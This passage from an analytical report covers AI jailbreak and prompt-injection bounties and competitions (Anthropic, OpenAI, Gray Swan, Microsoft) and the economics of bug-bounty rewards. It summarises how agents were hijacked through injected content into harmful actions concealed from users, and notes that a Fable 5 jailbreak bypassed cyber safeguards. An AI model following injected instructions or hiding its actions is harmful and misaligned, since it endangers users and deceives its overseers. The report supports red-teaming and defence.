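Anthropic has since extended the approach to cybersecurity. Its Fable 5 model had restrictions to stop people from creating cyberattacks, but Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported in June that someone had bypassed them soon after release. Anthropic responded by publishing a draft framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks and opening a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

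Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing the ratings with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The ratings would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Staff could use such a scale to recognise a dangerous jailbreak that gets the model to answer only some of the questions on a fixed list, but they would need to exercise more judgement.

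### OpenAI's biology bounties

In 2025 OpenAI ran biology bounties for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten questions about biological and chemical safety. It offered $25,000 to the first entrant to get GPT-5 to answer all ten with a single prompt, from a clean chat and without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. Testing began on 16 September. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* invited people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk.

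OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five questions and restricted testing to GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex. Applications opened on 23 April 2026. The main prize stayed at $25,000. OpenAI dropped the fixed prize for using several prompts but could still make smaller awards for partial success.

OpenAI (2026) turned this bounty into a continuing private programme on 9 July and raised the prize for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. The new amount applied to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, which left only GPT-5.6 in scope.

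OpenAI's pages for these bounties do not state how many people took part, how long they searched or whether anyone won. The higher prize does not show whether anyone succeeded. OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had succeeded and it wanted a more intensive search, because someone had succeeded, which showed that more testing was needed, or because a jailbreak of a more capable model would be more dangerous.

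Even if OpenAI announced that nobody had won, the result would not be directly comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI's main prize required a single prompt that got the model to answer every question, whereas Sharma and colleagues count any prompting method that works reliably across a subject, including an automated one. An attacker who could defeat GPT-5.5 with a different prompt for each question would be dangerous but would not qualify for OpenAI's full prize.

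### What a null result shows

Suppose that *n* people search for a universal jailbreak, each with the same chance *p* of finding one, and that their searches are independent. The probability that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the 183 active participants in Anthropic's first trial, the bound is about 3/183, or 1.6%. If each participant's true chance of success were higher than this, all 183 would fail less than 5% of the time.

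With a 1.6% chance of success each, about 16 of 1,000 similar attackers would succeed. To show that the chance of even one of them succeeding is at most 5%, a developer would need about 58,000 people to search and fail. A bounty with vetted entrants is unlikely to attract that many people. A null result can show that a jailbreak is hard for a typical entrant to find, but not that none exists.

The first trial could well have found no universal jailbreak even if its safeguards were weak enough to fail in public. In the public challenge, one of the 339 counted entrants or teams found a universal jailbreak, a rate of about 0.3%. If each of the first trial's 183 participants had had that chance, they would all have failed about 58% of the time. This doesn't show that the prototype was equally weak, because the two trials used different questions and probably different classifiers.

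The calculation also assumes that all participants are equally skilled. Suppose only five of the 183 are capable of finding the jailbreak, and each has a 30% chance of doing so. All five would fail about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and the other 178 failures add no information about what an expert can do. Five failed searches by experts give a 95% upper bound of 45% on an expert's chance of success. The 1.6% bound can still hold for the average member of a mixed group, if the participants are a random sample of that group. But the developer is more worried about the best attackers, and people who pass a test of ethical judgement are not a random sample of attackers.

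Shared ideas reduce the number of independent searches. Jailbreakers read the same papers and forums, so many of them probably begin with the same techniques. If a classifier blocks one of those techniques, the failures of everyone who tried it amount to little more than one observation. If 183 people provided only as much information as 20 independent searchers, the upper bound would rise from 1.6% to about 14%. The right number is hard to know because developers rarely publish how much entrants' methods overlapped.

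Time is another limitation. The estimates for the first trial imply an average of 16 to 26 hours per active participant. In the later rounds, universal jailbreaks of the older classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Many people in the first trial may therefore have stopped before they had a realistic chance of finding one. The February challenge would also have produced a null result if Anthropic had closed it after five days.

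However, some features of the trials make a null result more informative. Anthropic described the system's architecture to participants in the first trial, told them which answers had passed and let them resubmit once. Real attackers would not usually have this help, but they would have other advantages, including unlimited time and freedom from the contest's rules.

A series of bounties can also be more useful than a single one, because a developer that keeps the questions, prizes and access similar can compare how many jailbreaks entrants find in different versions of its safeguards. Outsiders can make the same comparison if the developer publishes the hours and attempts, as Anthropic did, but not if it only announces that nobody won a prize.

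### Competitions that pay many entrants

When only the first winner receives the main prize, the developer may learn very little until someone wins. Researchers have a reason to keep promising ideas private, and those who expect to finish second have little reason to continue. Anthropic's sliding scale reduces this problem by paying for partial success. Another approach is a competition that pays for many successful attacks and publishes how often they worked.

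Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, held a competition to defeat models' safeguards with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as sponsors of the $171,800 prize pool. Participants attacked 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated settings, through direct chat or prompt injection. They won money for the number of successful attacks, for speed, and for being first to break a particular target.

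*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI models to violate their rules, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Participants succeeded against every model in every type of task they tested. Prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. An AI system judged the entries first, and experts at UK AISI could review appeals.

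Success was much easier here than in Anthropic's bounties, because an entrant needed to cause only one specified violation. The prize pool came to less than $3 per success. Anthropic paid $13,750 for each entrant who cleared its public challenge, but received only four examples. A competition is therefore better for measuring how often a model fails, while a bounty for a universal jailbreak gives people a reason to spend weeks on one difficult attack.

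Gray Swan followed with a competition on prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 over three weeks. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to make the agent perform a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

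Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lower rate represents about 60 successes in 12,000 attempts, enough to measure improvement in later models. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate for most models, but the rate should have fallen if participants had been using up a small number of weaknesses.

The results also support the concern about unequal skill, since Dziemian and colleagues found that a few participants had a disproportionate influence on them. When they grouped successful attacks with nearly identical wording, every attack in the largest group came from one participant. Those attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Without that participant, the competition would have produced fewer successes and missed much of the evidence that one approach could defeat many models.

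Paying for quantity lets entrants collect successes by repeating a method that already works. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies but kept attacks that differed slightly, because they had no clear rule for deciding which ones counted as the same. The duplicate problem matters less when the purpose is to measure a failure rate, but a developer that wanted a list of separate weaknesses to repair would still have to sort through thousands of similar attacks.

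The success rates do not measure how often attacks would work against real products. Attacks were easier in the competition because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and because Gray Swan asked vendors to turn off their safeguard classifiers. The competition also tested each attack only once, and some successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them. An entry could therefore count as a success but miss the 50% reproducibility threshold in OpenAI's Safety programme.

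Some competitions use a design between these two. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) offered the top four teams a total of $10,000, with $4,000 for first place and $1,000 for fourth. Microsoft could extend the challenge if fewer than four teams had solved at least 10% of the levels. The four prizes gave teams a reason to continue after someone else had solved a level, but the fifth-placed team received nothing.

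Gray Swan has since made its prompt-injection competition a recurring event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five rounds in 2026, the latest in August. It also describes a three-week public bounty, under way in November and sponsored by Reflection and other developers, in which participants attack agents in the software that customers use. The results should be more informative about deployed products than those from the earlier simulations.

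## How much the programmes pay and how a reward is calculated

Developers announce the prize for a universal jailbreak in advance, such as the $50,000 that OpenAI offers in its biology programme. The reward for finding a security vulnerability in ChatGPT is much harder to predict. In late March 2026, OpenAI advertised up to $100,000 for a security flaw, but its average payment over the previous three months was $590.95, according to Bugcrowd figures that Quinn reported.

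News stories usually report the advertised maximum, which companies reserve for exceptional findings. The range for each severity level is more useful to most researchers. OpenAI's maximum was $20,000, for example, but its Bugcrowd page listed $200 to $6,500 per vulnerability, so even a critical flaw normally earned no more than $6,500.

Published averages give only a rough idea of the typical payment. They are means, so one large award can raise them far above what most people received, and they leave out every report that earned nothing.

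### What OpenAI has paid since 2023

OpenAI's programme began in April 2023 with rewards from $200 for a low-severity flaw to $20,000 for an exceptional one. Within about a day, OpenAI had accepted 14 reports and paid an average of $1,287.50. Most of the 14 earned $200 to $300, and one earned $6,500, according to Pringle. If the average covers all 14, OpenAI paid $18,025 in total, 36% of it for that one report. The median payment must have been between $200 and $300, less than a quarter of the average.

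The average reward fell over the next two months, according to Entrepreneur and The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* gives the number of reports OpenAI had rewarded when it raised its maximum payout in March 2025.

| Date | Advertised maximum | Rewarded reports to date | Average payment | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
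| 12 April 2023 | $20,000 | 14 | $1,287.50 | Pringle |
| Mid-April 2023 | $20,000 | 23 | $1,054 | Entrepreneur |
| Mid-June 2023 | $20,000 | 50 | $786 | The Record |
| 26 March 2025 | $100,000 | 209 | – | eWeek |
| Late March 2026 | $100,000 | 417 | $590.95 (last three months) | Quinn |

The June 2023 average still includes the large early award. OpenAI paid an average of only about $560 for the 27 reports it rewarded between mid-April and mid-June, close to the figure for early 2026. The typical payment therefore seems to have changed little in three years, although the maximum rose fivefold.

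The new maximum applied only to what OpenAI called "exceptional and differentiated critical findings", according to Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*. OpenAI also ran a promotion until 30 April 2025 for insecure direct object references, flaws that let a user open someone else's record by changing an identifier in a request. The promotion doubled the usual range from $200–$6,500 to $400–$13,000 for flaws in Bugcrowd's three highest priority ratings, P1 to P3.

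Nobody can have received $100,000 in the first quarter of 2026, if the Bugcrowd average covers every payment and none was below $200. A single award of that size would have required at least 256 payments in the quarter to keep the average down to $590.95, and OpenAI had rewarded only about 208 reports in the whole year since it raised the maximum. By similar reasoning, at most 6% of the quarter's payments can have reached $6,500:

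(590.95 − 200) / (6,500 − 200) ≈ 0.062

OpenAI rewarded reports more often after it raised its maximum reward in March 2025. The total number of rewarded reports rose from 209 to 409 in the following year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That is about 17 a month, up from nine a month before the increase. The larger maximum may have attracted more researchers, but OpenAI also released new products that year, including the Atlas browser, and researchers had better AI tools for finding flaws. It isn't possible to tell from the totals how much each of these contributed.

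Payments in the Safety programme, which has a $7,500 maximum, have been smaller. A few days after the March 2026 launch, Quinn found two rewarded reports, averaging $500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from later in 2026, lists six rewarded reports in total and a three-month average of $250. The programme's minimum is $250, so every payment in those three months must have been that amount. The post gives July 2025 as the programme's start date, so OpenAI may have run it privately before the public launch.

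### The November 2026 formula

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI raised its ranges for security flaws and introduced new bonuses. Staff now choose a base reward according to severity and multiply it by any bonuses that apply:

reward = base × report quality × campaign × loyalty

OpenAI pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, Codex or the API Platform, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. The maximum base reward for an exceptional critical flaw is still $100,000.

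The quality bonus pays researchers 15% more if they supply a reproducible demonstration, according to the French technology site Clubic. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI offers it because a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug, shows when someone can exploit it and demonstrates its impact, which makes it easier for engineers to develop a fix.

The campaign bonus is for flaws in features that OpenAI wants tested soon, usually because it has just released them. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a factor of 1.30. The loyalty bonus grows as a researcher moves up its five tiers. OpenAI calls the top tier "31337", hackers' spelling of "eleet", or elite.

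OpenAI illustrated the change with two examples. In the first, a researcher finds a way to take over a ChatGPT account with a single click. OpenAI would previously have paid $6,500. With the highest ordinary base and all three bonuses, the researcher would now receive:

$30,000 × 1.15 × 1.30 × 1.15 = $51,577

The other example is an exceptional critical flaw, with the same bonuses:

$100,000 × 1.15 × 1.30 × 1.15 = $171,925

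This is the source of the $172,000 in the headlines. Clubic points out that OpenAI presented the sum as an illustration and had not paid it to anyone. The $51,577 is also an illustration.

The last factor, for loyalty, can be calculated from the totals. Dividing $171,925 by $100,000 × 1.15 × 1.30 gives exactly 1.15, and the same factor reproduces the account-takeover reward to within a dollar. The totals also confirm that OpenAI multiplies the bonuses, because adding 15%, 30% and 15% would give rewards of $48,000 and $160,000.

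Most of the increase in the account-takeover example comes from the base reward, which rose by a factor of about 4.6, from $6,500 to $30,000. Bonuses then multiply it by 1.72. A newcomer who found the same flaw outside a campaign and supplied a good proof of concept could still receive $34,500. For an exceptional flaw, the whole increase comes from bonuses, so a researcher who qualifies for none of them can earn no more than in 2025.

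The judgement about severity also affects the reward more than the bonuses do. A researcher with all three bonuses would need a base reward of about $17,450 to match someone who received the full $30,000 base and no bonuses. A researcher can calculate the final sum only after OpenAI's staff decide where in the range the flaw belongs.

Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of OpenAI's reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A midpoint is halfway between the lowest and highest rewards on offer, and does not show how much OpenAI will pay. The figure also excludes low-severity flaws. If most rewarded reports still concern low-severity flaws, as the early payments suggest, the average payment could rise much less than fourfold.

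### What the bonuses encourage

OpenAI pays extra for flaws in new features. Anthropic's public programme instead counts a product or feature in beta or research preview as "non-core" for a month after its release, under the policy that Anthropic published in May 2026. Bounty programmes generally pay less for flaws in non-core systems.

Either policy can be defended. A new feature probably has many flaws that the developer's own engineers would find within weeks, so a developer that pays outsiders the full rate will buy some reports it did not need. However, attackers can use the feature from the day it is released, and in week two they may exploit a flaw that the engineers would not have found until week five. OpenAI's policy makes more sense for a feature that immediately reaches many users or has access to sensitive data, while Anthropic's suits an experimental feature with few users.

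Anthropic pays only for reports that include a working proof of concept, while OpenAI offers a bonus for good ones. A 15% bonus is worth $4,500 on a critical flaw with the highest base reward but only $75 on a $500 flaw, so it gives researchers little reason to spend an extra day improving a report on a minor flaw. That may be what OpenAI wants.

The loyalty bonus is harder to justify by the severity of the flaw, since an account takeover is just as dangerous when a newcomer reports it. OpenAI may expect experienced participants to send fewer invalid reports, or it may want to keep them from moving to another company's programme. The bonus also means that newcomers earn less than repeat participants for the same flaw, which could discourage specialists with new methods from taking part.

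OpenAI starts from a base reward and adds bonuses, whereas Meta starts from a maximum and makes deductions. A researcher could receive the same sum under either system, but comparing the published figures directly would make OpenAI look less generous than it is, because its $30,000 excludes bonuses and Meta's maximum is already the reward for the worst case.

### Amounts at other programmes

Google sets its AI rewards by product and type of flaw. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* explains that a flaw in Google Search earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, a research assistant with fewer users. The highest rewards are for attacks that make an AI system take harmful actions or leak sensitive data. The post gives a maximum of $20,000. Infosecurity Magazine reported a top reward of $30,000 when the programme opened in October 2025, and bonuses probably explain the difference.

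Outside the AI laboratories, Microsoft's code-hosting company GitHub (2026) published a reward table in July 2026 for researchers it invites. Rewards range from $1,000 for a low-severity flaw to $30,000 or more for a critical one.

| Programme | Published amounts | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Base up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and $100,000 for exceptional ones; up to $172,000 with bonuses | Pogorelec, November 2026 |
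| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | $250 to $7,500 | *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, 2026, for the minimum; SecurityWeek, March 2026, for the maximum |
| Anthropic on HackerOne | $100, at Anthropic's discretion, for reports that lead to a documentation change or a third party's fix | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Up to $20,000, probably before bonuses | *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, 2026 |
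| GitHub, invited researchers | $1,000 for low severity to $30,000 or more for critical | GitHub, July 2026 |

The $100 awards in Anthropic's policy are for special cases, so they are no guide to what the company pays for an ordinary vulnerability.

### Are the rewards too low?

A report from the security company Parameter in October 2026 gave critics of OpenAI's rewards a clear example. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) explains that a flaw in ChatGPT let an attacker read a user's private conversations, including ones never shared, and act from the user's account once the user opened a link to a shared conversation. The flaw was in MathLive, an outside library that ChatGPT used to display mathematics. Parameter tested the attack only on its own accounts and found no evidence that anyone had used it against real users.

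Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October. Three days later OpenAI raised the flaw's rating from P2 to P1, the highest priority, and by 26 October it had blocked the attack in the web version of ChatGPT. It paid Parameter $5,000, even though the faulty code came from a supplier. The developer Simon Willison thought the payment might be low, given how much the flaw could have exposed.

He compares the payment with the potential harm, and almost any bounty looks small by that standard. A flaw that exposes the conversations of everyone who opens a link could cost users and the company far more than $172,000. But a developer only has to pay enough for capable people to search its products and report what they find, not the full value of the harm it avoids.

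OpenAI received Parameter's report and more than 400 others under the old rates. Some researchers were therefore willing to work for those sums, although a security company may also value the publicity. OpenAI has no way to count the people who looked at the rates and chose to search elsewhere.

The Record reported that in June 2023 OpenAI's $20,000 maximum was similar to the top payouts in recent Bugcrowd programmes for Okta and Netflix and lower than those for Tesla and Sophos. More than 4,500 researchers had signed up for OpenAI's programme, more than for any of the other four except Tesla's, which had about 5,000.

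By 2026, OpenAI's ordinary rewards for critical flaws had fallen behind those of its competitors. Punto Informatico describes the old sums as rather low by comparison, citing Parameter's $5,000. GitHub was offering invited researchers at least $30,000 for a critical flaw when OpenAI's usual limit was $6,500. Invited researchers have usually proved their ability, so a company can afford to pay them more, but that alone probably doesn't explain a more than fourfold difference.

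Another payment suggests that OpenAI did not always pay close to that limit. *URGENT*, a paper about a report by the independent researcher Adam Uzonyi, describes a ChatGPT response that contained detailed information from outside his account. According to the paper, OpenAI's programme rated the report P1, or critical, and paid $2,000. The paper gives the researcher's side, and it only suggests possible causes of the response. If the sum is right, a critical report could earn less than a third of the $6,500 in OpenAI's own example.

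Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, gave The Record a different explanation in 2023 for why OpenAI might not award many prizes. He said OpenAI had few systems exposed to the internet compared with an old company that had grown through acquisitions, such as a carmaker he had worked with. He also said the publicity had drawn in many beginners who were not yet finding critical flaws. Both points would help to explain a low average even if OpenAI was not being ungenerous. The first is weaker now that OpenAI has a browser, a coding agent and connections to other companies' services.

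The average payment alone is not enough to tell whether OpenAI was paying modest sums for moderate flaws or nearly its usual limit for a few serious ones. For example, 50 payments of $590 would give almost the same average as 47 payments of $250 and three of $5,900. An outsider would need to know the severity of each flaw to distinguish these cases, and in 2023 OpenAI published no information about the vulnerabilities that researchers had reported through Bugcrowd.

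*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* makes a similar complaint about the Safety programme. The post says robust products are the most likely reason for its few small payments, but that too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. It suggests that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected reports with the amounts paid. This would be an easy way for OpenAI to answer its critics, at least for flaws it has already fixed.

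OpenAI has responded mainly by paying more. In 2025 it said that its higher maximum reward reflected its commitment to "rewarding meaningful, high-impact security research", but the usual limit for critical flaws stayed the same. The November 2026 increase raised the base reward for critical flaws to GitHub's level, which addressed the stronger part of the criticism. OpenAI announced this increase five days after Parameter published its findings, but the case may have had little to do with it, because a new reward system takes time to prepare.

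Parameter may still be paid more, because the flaw it reported closely resembles the one-click account takeover in OpenAI's illustration and its bounty was recent enough for OpenAI's 30-day top-up. Pogorelec notes that the top-up covers base and loyalty awards. If OpenAI gave the flaw the highest ordinary base award, it would owe Parameter another $25,000 before any loyalty bonus.

The criticism still applies to the Safety programme, since OpenAI announced the November increase for security flaws. When the Safety programme opened in March 2026, its $7,500 maximum was slightly above the usual limit for a critical security flaw. It is now a quarter of the highest ordinary base reward. A researcher who uses hidden text on a web page to hijack Atlas therefore has a much stronger financial reason to look for a faulty permission check behind the hijack, because finding one might qualify the report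 for the Security programme. This could lead to better fixes where such a fault exists. If the agent simply followed text it should have ignored, the reward is still at most $7,500, however much private data the attack exposes.

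## What a search costs and earns

For a researcher who uses AI tools, whether to begin a search comes down to a short formula:

expected profit = *p*(1 − *d*)*B* − *T* − *wh*

Here *p* is the chance of finding a valid flaw, *d* the chance that the flaw is a duplicate, *B* the reward and *T* the token cost. The last term is the researcher's labour, *h* hours valued at *w* per hour.

### The formula with Hacktron's figures

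Hacktron's search of OpenAI's systems in July 2026 earned a $6,500 reward from OpenAI, according to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*. The researchers put their token bill at less than $3,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*.

Suppose the token bill was the full $3,000, the researchers' time cost nothing and there was no risk of a duplicate. The search then breaks even when the chance of success, *p*, equals the token bill divided by the reward, *T*/*B*. That chance is 46% for a $6,500 reward, 10% for $30,000 (OpenAI's highest ordinary base reward since November 2026) and 6% for $51,577 (the total in OpenAI's account-takeover illustration). At $590.95, OpenAI's average payment in early 2026, the researchers would lose about $2,400 even if success were certain.

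Labour raises these thresholds considerably. The table below includes an illustrative 20 hours of work at $100 an hour, which brings the total cost to $5,000. The last column is also based on an illustrative duplicate rate of a quarter of valid reports.

| Reward | Chance needed, tokens only | With 20 hours of labour | With labour and 25% duplicates |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $6,500 | 46% | 77% | Cannot break even |
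| $7,500 | 40% | 67% | 89% |
| $30,000 | 10% | 17% | 22% |
| $51,577 | 6% | 10% | 13% |
| $100,000 | 3% | 5% | 7% |

The $3,000 is an upper bound on what the OpenAI search cost, because it covers a two-month project in which three researchers also found flaws in systems at Slack, Zoom and Meta. If a third of the money went on OpenAI, the chance of a $6,500 payout needed to break even would be 15% instead of 46%. The labour may also have been less than 20 hours, since the researchers said the OpenAI part took "just a few hours of human time".

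When several programmes might pay for the same flaw, the researcher adds up *p*(1 − *d*)*B* across them but bears most of the search cost only once. This helps only if the programmes accept the flaw. India TV's *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems* reports that OpenAI paid Hacktron for the weakness in OpenAI's own systems but treated the flaw in the forum software as out of scope. Some of Hacktron's costs therefore went on work that the bounty did not cover.

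Hacktron's figures give no estimate of *p*, because they come from a search that succeeded. A researcher who spends $3,000 on each of three searches and succeeds once has spent $9,000 to earn $6,500. The upper bound applies only to Hacktron's search, and the usual cost of a success could be higher.

A search that breaks even on average is still risky. At a 10% chance of success, ten searches in a row would all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), in which case the researcher would have lost $30,000 on tokens alone. A company that runs many searches can absorb the loss more easily than a student.

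Researchers can reduce the risk by stopping early. Suppose $500 is enough to tell whether a target looks promising, and half of targets don't. Someone who spends the other $2,500 only on the promising ones spends an average of $1,750 per target, which lowers the break-even chance at $6,500 to 27%.

### Tokens, hours and rivals

Hacktron has published the costs of another project, in which Claude Opus turned a flaw in Chrome's code into a working exploit for an outdated copy of Chrome inside the Discord app. The work took a week, 2.3 billion tokens and $2,283 in fees, plus about 20 hours of a researcher's time to get the model out of dead ends. At $100 an hour, the labour would have cost nearly as much as the tokens.

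Researchers spend much of their time checking what the model suggests. YesWeHack's *'AI a force multiplier not a replacement', small vs large models* describes a week of tests by a hunter called Xclow3n. One AI-assisted method produced 14 confirmed vulnerabilities in 20 minutes and another found nothing useful, but most of the findings "fell apart" when he tried to exploit them. YesWeHack runs bounty programmes, so it benefits if human hunters remain necessary, but the Chrome project also needed a person's help.

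The choice of model affects both *p* and *T*. LiveOverflow, who compared models for Hacktron's scanning system, argues that a small model with a 50% chance of finding a flaw is a better buy than a large one that has a 90% chance but costs ten times as much. Suppose the large model costs $1,000 a run. Four runs of the small one cost $400 and, if they are independent, have a 94% chance of finding the flaw. The argument fails if the small model cannot do the task at all, because repeated runs would not help. When Hacktron gave five models the same working exploit to use on a new target, two frontier models succeeded and three open models did not.

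Researchers with a subscription may not pay for each additional token. Exame (2026) reports that one of the Hacktron researchers described the team as three people with Claude and Codex subscriptions. Once someone has paid for a month, another search within the usage limit takes time but no more money. A $500 reward could then justify a search that would not be worth running if it cost $3,000.

Cheaper tools also help a researcher's rivals. In a YesWeHack survey, 91% of hunters said they used AI for bounty work. Suppose ten equally skilled people look for the same flaw, and each has a 10% chance of finding it. Somebody finds it 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Only the first is paid, so each person's chance of payment is a tenth of that, or 6.5%. If better tools raise everyone's chance of finding the flaw to 50%, somebody finds it almost every time, but each person's chance of payment rises only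 to 10%. In the formula, *d* rises from 35% to 80%.

Most of the benefit in this example goes to the developer, which is now almost certain to hear about the flaw and still pays only one reward. A researcher gains much more from a tool, or an idea about where to look, that the other nine don't have.

The developer can reduce duplicate reports by fixing flaws quickly. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) points out that other people can keep finding a flaw until the company repairs it, so a slow repair means more unpaid work for researchers. OpenAI fixed the flaw that Hacktron reported within about 14 hours.

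### What the developer gets for its money

The developer pays nothing for failed searches. If 20 people each spend $3,000 on tokens and one finds a flaw that earns a $6,500 bounty, the developer gets $60,000 worth of searching for $6,500. But it cannot rely on the other 19 to keep searching for long if they care mainly about money.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for flaws in the Chrome and Firefox web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, an average of $1,158. Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox, an average of $3,000. Reports to the two programmes accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

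Each programme cost a little over $190,000 a year, which would pay for only a small security team. The researchers concluded that both compared favourably with hiring full-time staff. SecurityWeek, reporting on the study, put the advantage at two to hundreds of times. Bug hunters typically earned less from bounties than from a full-time job, and most of those who received a reward received only one.

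A bounty programme looks less favourable compared with salaries once the developer counts its own work. Sridhar and Ng cite an analysis of public programmes on HackerOne and Bugcrowd that found an average cost of $85,000 a year and 156 distinct vulnerabilities, or about $545 each. That figure leaves out platform subscriptions, management and staff time spent sifting reports.

Finifter and colleagues also compared how the two browsers set their rewards. Google paid little for most flaws but offered a few large rewards, while Mozilla paid a fixed amount. Google rewarded more than twice as many reports for about the same money. The chance of a large reward may have attracted more work, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the browsers differed in other ways and Firefox had far more critical flaws. Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* now offers a range of rewards too, with up to $20,000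 for a flaw rated high or critical. OpenAI's rewards have a low average and a high maximum, like those of the old Chrome programme.

### Why returns fall

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied the rewards and dates published by 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a programme's launch, then declined roughly in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. The discovery rate after ten months would therefore be about 40% of the rate after one month.

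Within a single programme, a researcher's rewards grew with each additional flaw, but the chance of finding another fell faster. Maillart and colleagues multiplied the two to estimate the expected payoff, which declined as *k*^−0.45, where *k* is the number of flaws. At the tenth flaw, it was about 35% of what it was at the first. Across all programmes, the expected payoff rose slightly with *k*, so a researcher did better by moving between companies than by staying with one. The calculation leaves out the cost of searching, for which there were no data.

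The developer's best response is to attract more people. In these programmes, the number of flaws found grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so doubling the researchers went with about 2.1 times as many flaws. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to differences in skill and outlook. Each person eventually runs out of flaws that suit their methods, while a newcomer brings different methods. They therefore doubt that a company should use its bounty mainly to identify people to hire.

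This argument may be weaker for researchers who rely on the same few AI models. Ten people who give Claude similar instructions are probably less independent than ten people who learned their methods separately, so an AI developer could receive many more reports without learning about many more flaws.

Studies disagree about whether new programmes draw researchers away from old ones. In the simplest model that Maillart and colleagues tested, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng object that the cause could run the other way, with companies starting programmes because existing ones are receiving many reports.

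Sridhar and Ng used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, with more than 3,800 monthly observations of public and private programmes. To separate cause from effect, they used major data breaches, which may prompt companies to start programmes for reasons unrelated to how many reports other programmes receive. They found that new programmes had no statistically significant effect on existing ones. This is the better test, but a small effect could still exist. Ng also worked for HackerOne, which benefits if customers believe that new programmes do not harm them.

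Both studies found that programmes receive fewer reports as they age. A developer can counter this by giving researchers new code to examine, which AI developers do constantly. OpenAI pays extra for bugs found in recently released features, which closely matches the advice of Maillart and colleagues to raise rewards temporarily after a major release.

### What a higher reward buys

Sridhar and Ng estimate that, for the median programme, a 10% increase in rewards brings only 1% to 2% more valid reports (an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2). They conclude that people hunt largely for reasons other than money, such as reputation or the chance of a job. Their data did not include the severity of the flaws, so they could not tell whether higher rewards brought reports of more serious flaws.

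*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines an increase in Google's bug bounty rewards in July 2024. Most of the researchers worked at Google. The maximum reward for the company's most sensitive products rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important ones stayed the same. In the 18 months before the change and the six months from July combined, 487 outsiders reported 957 distinct vulnerabilities.

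Google received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month after the increase (95% confidence interval 4 to 22). The elasticity was 0.21, close to the earlier estimate, but 7.24 for the most sensitive products. Reports about those products increased from about one every three months to more than three a month, while the average payment rose from $7,417 to $16,626.

The exact value of 7.24 deserves little weight because it is based on about six flaws before the change and 20 after it, and its confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32. Google also launched a separate Cloud bounty in October 2024, and the overall increase disappeared when Wang and colleagues excluded Cloud flaws from the analysis. The increase in reports about the most sensitive products remained, so that finding is fairly strong.

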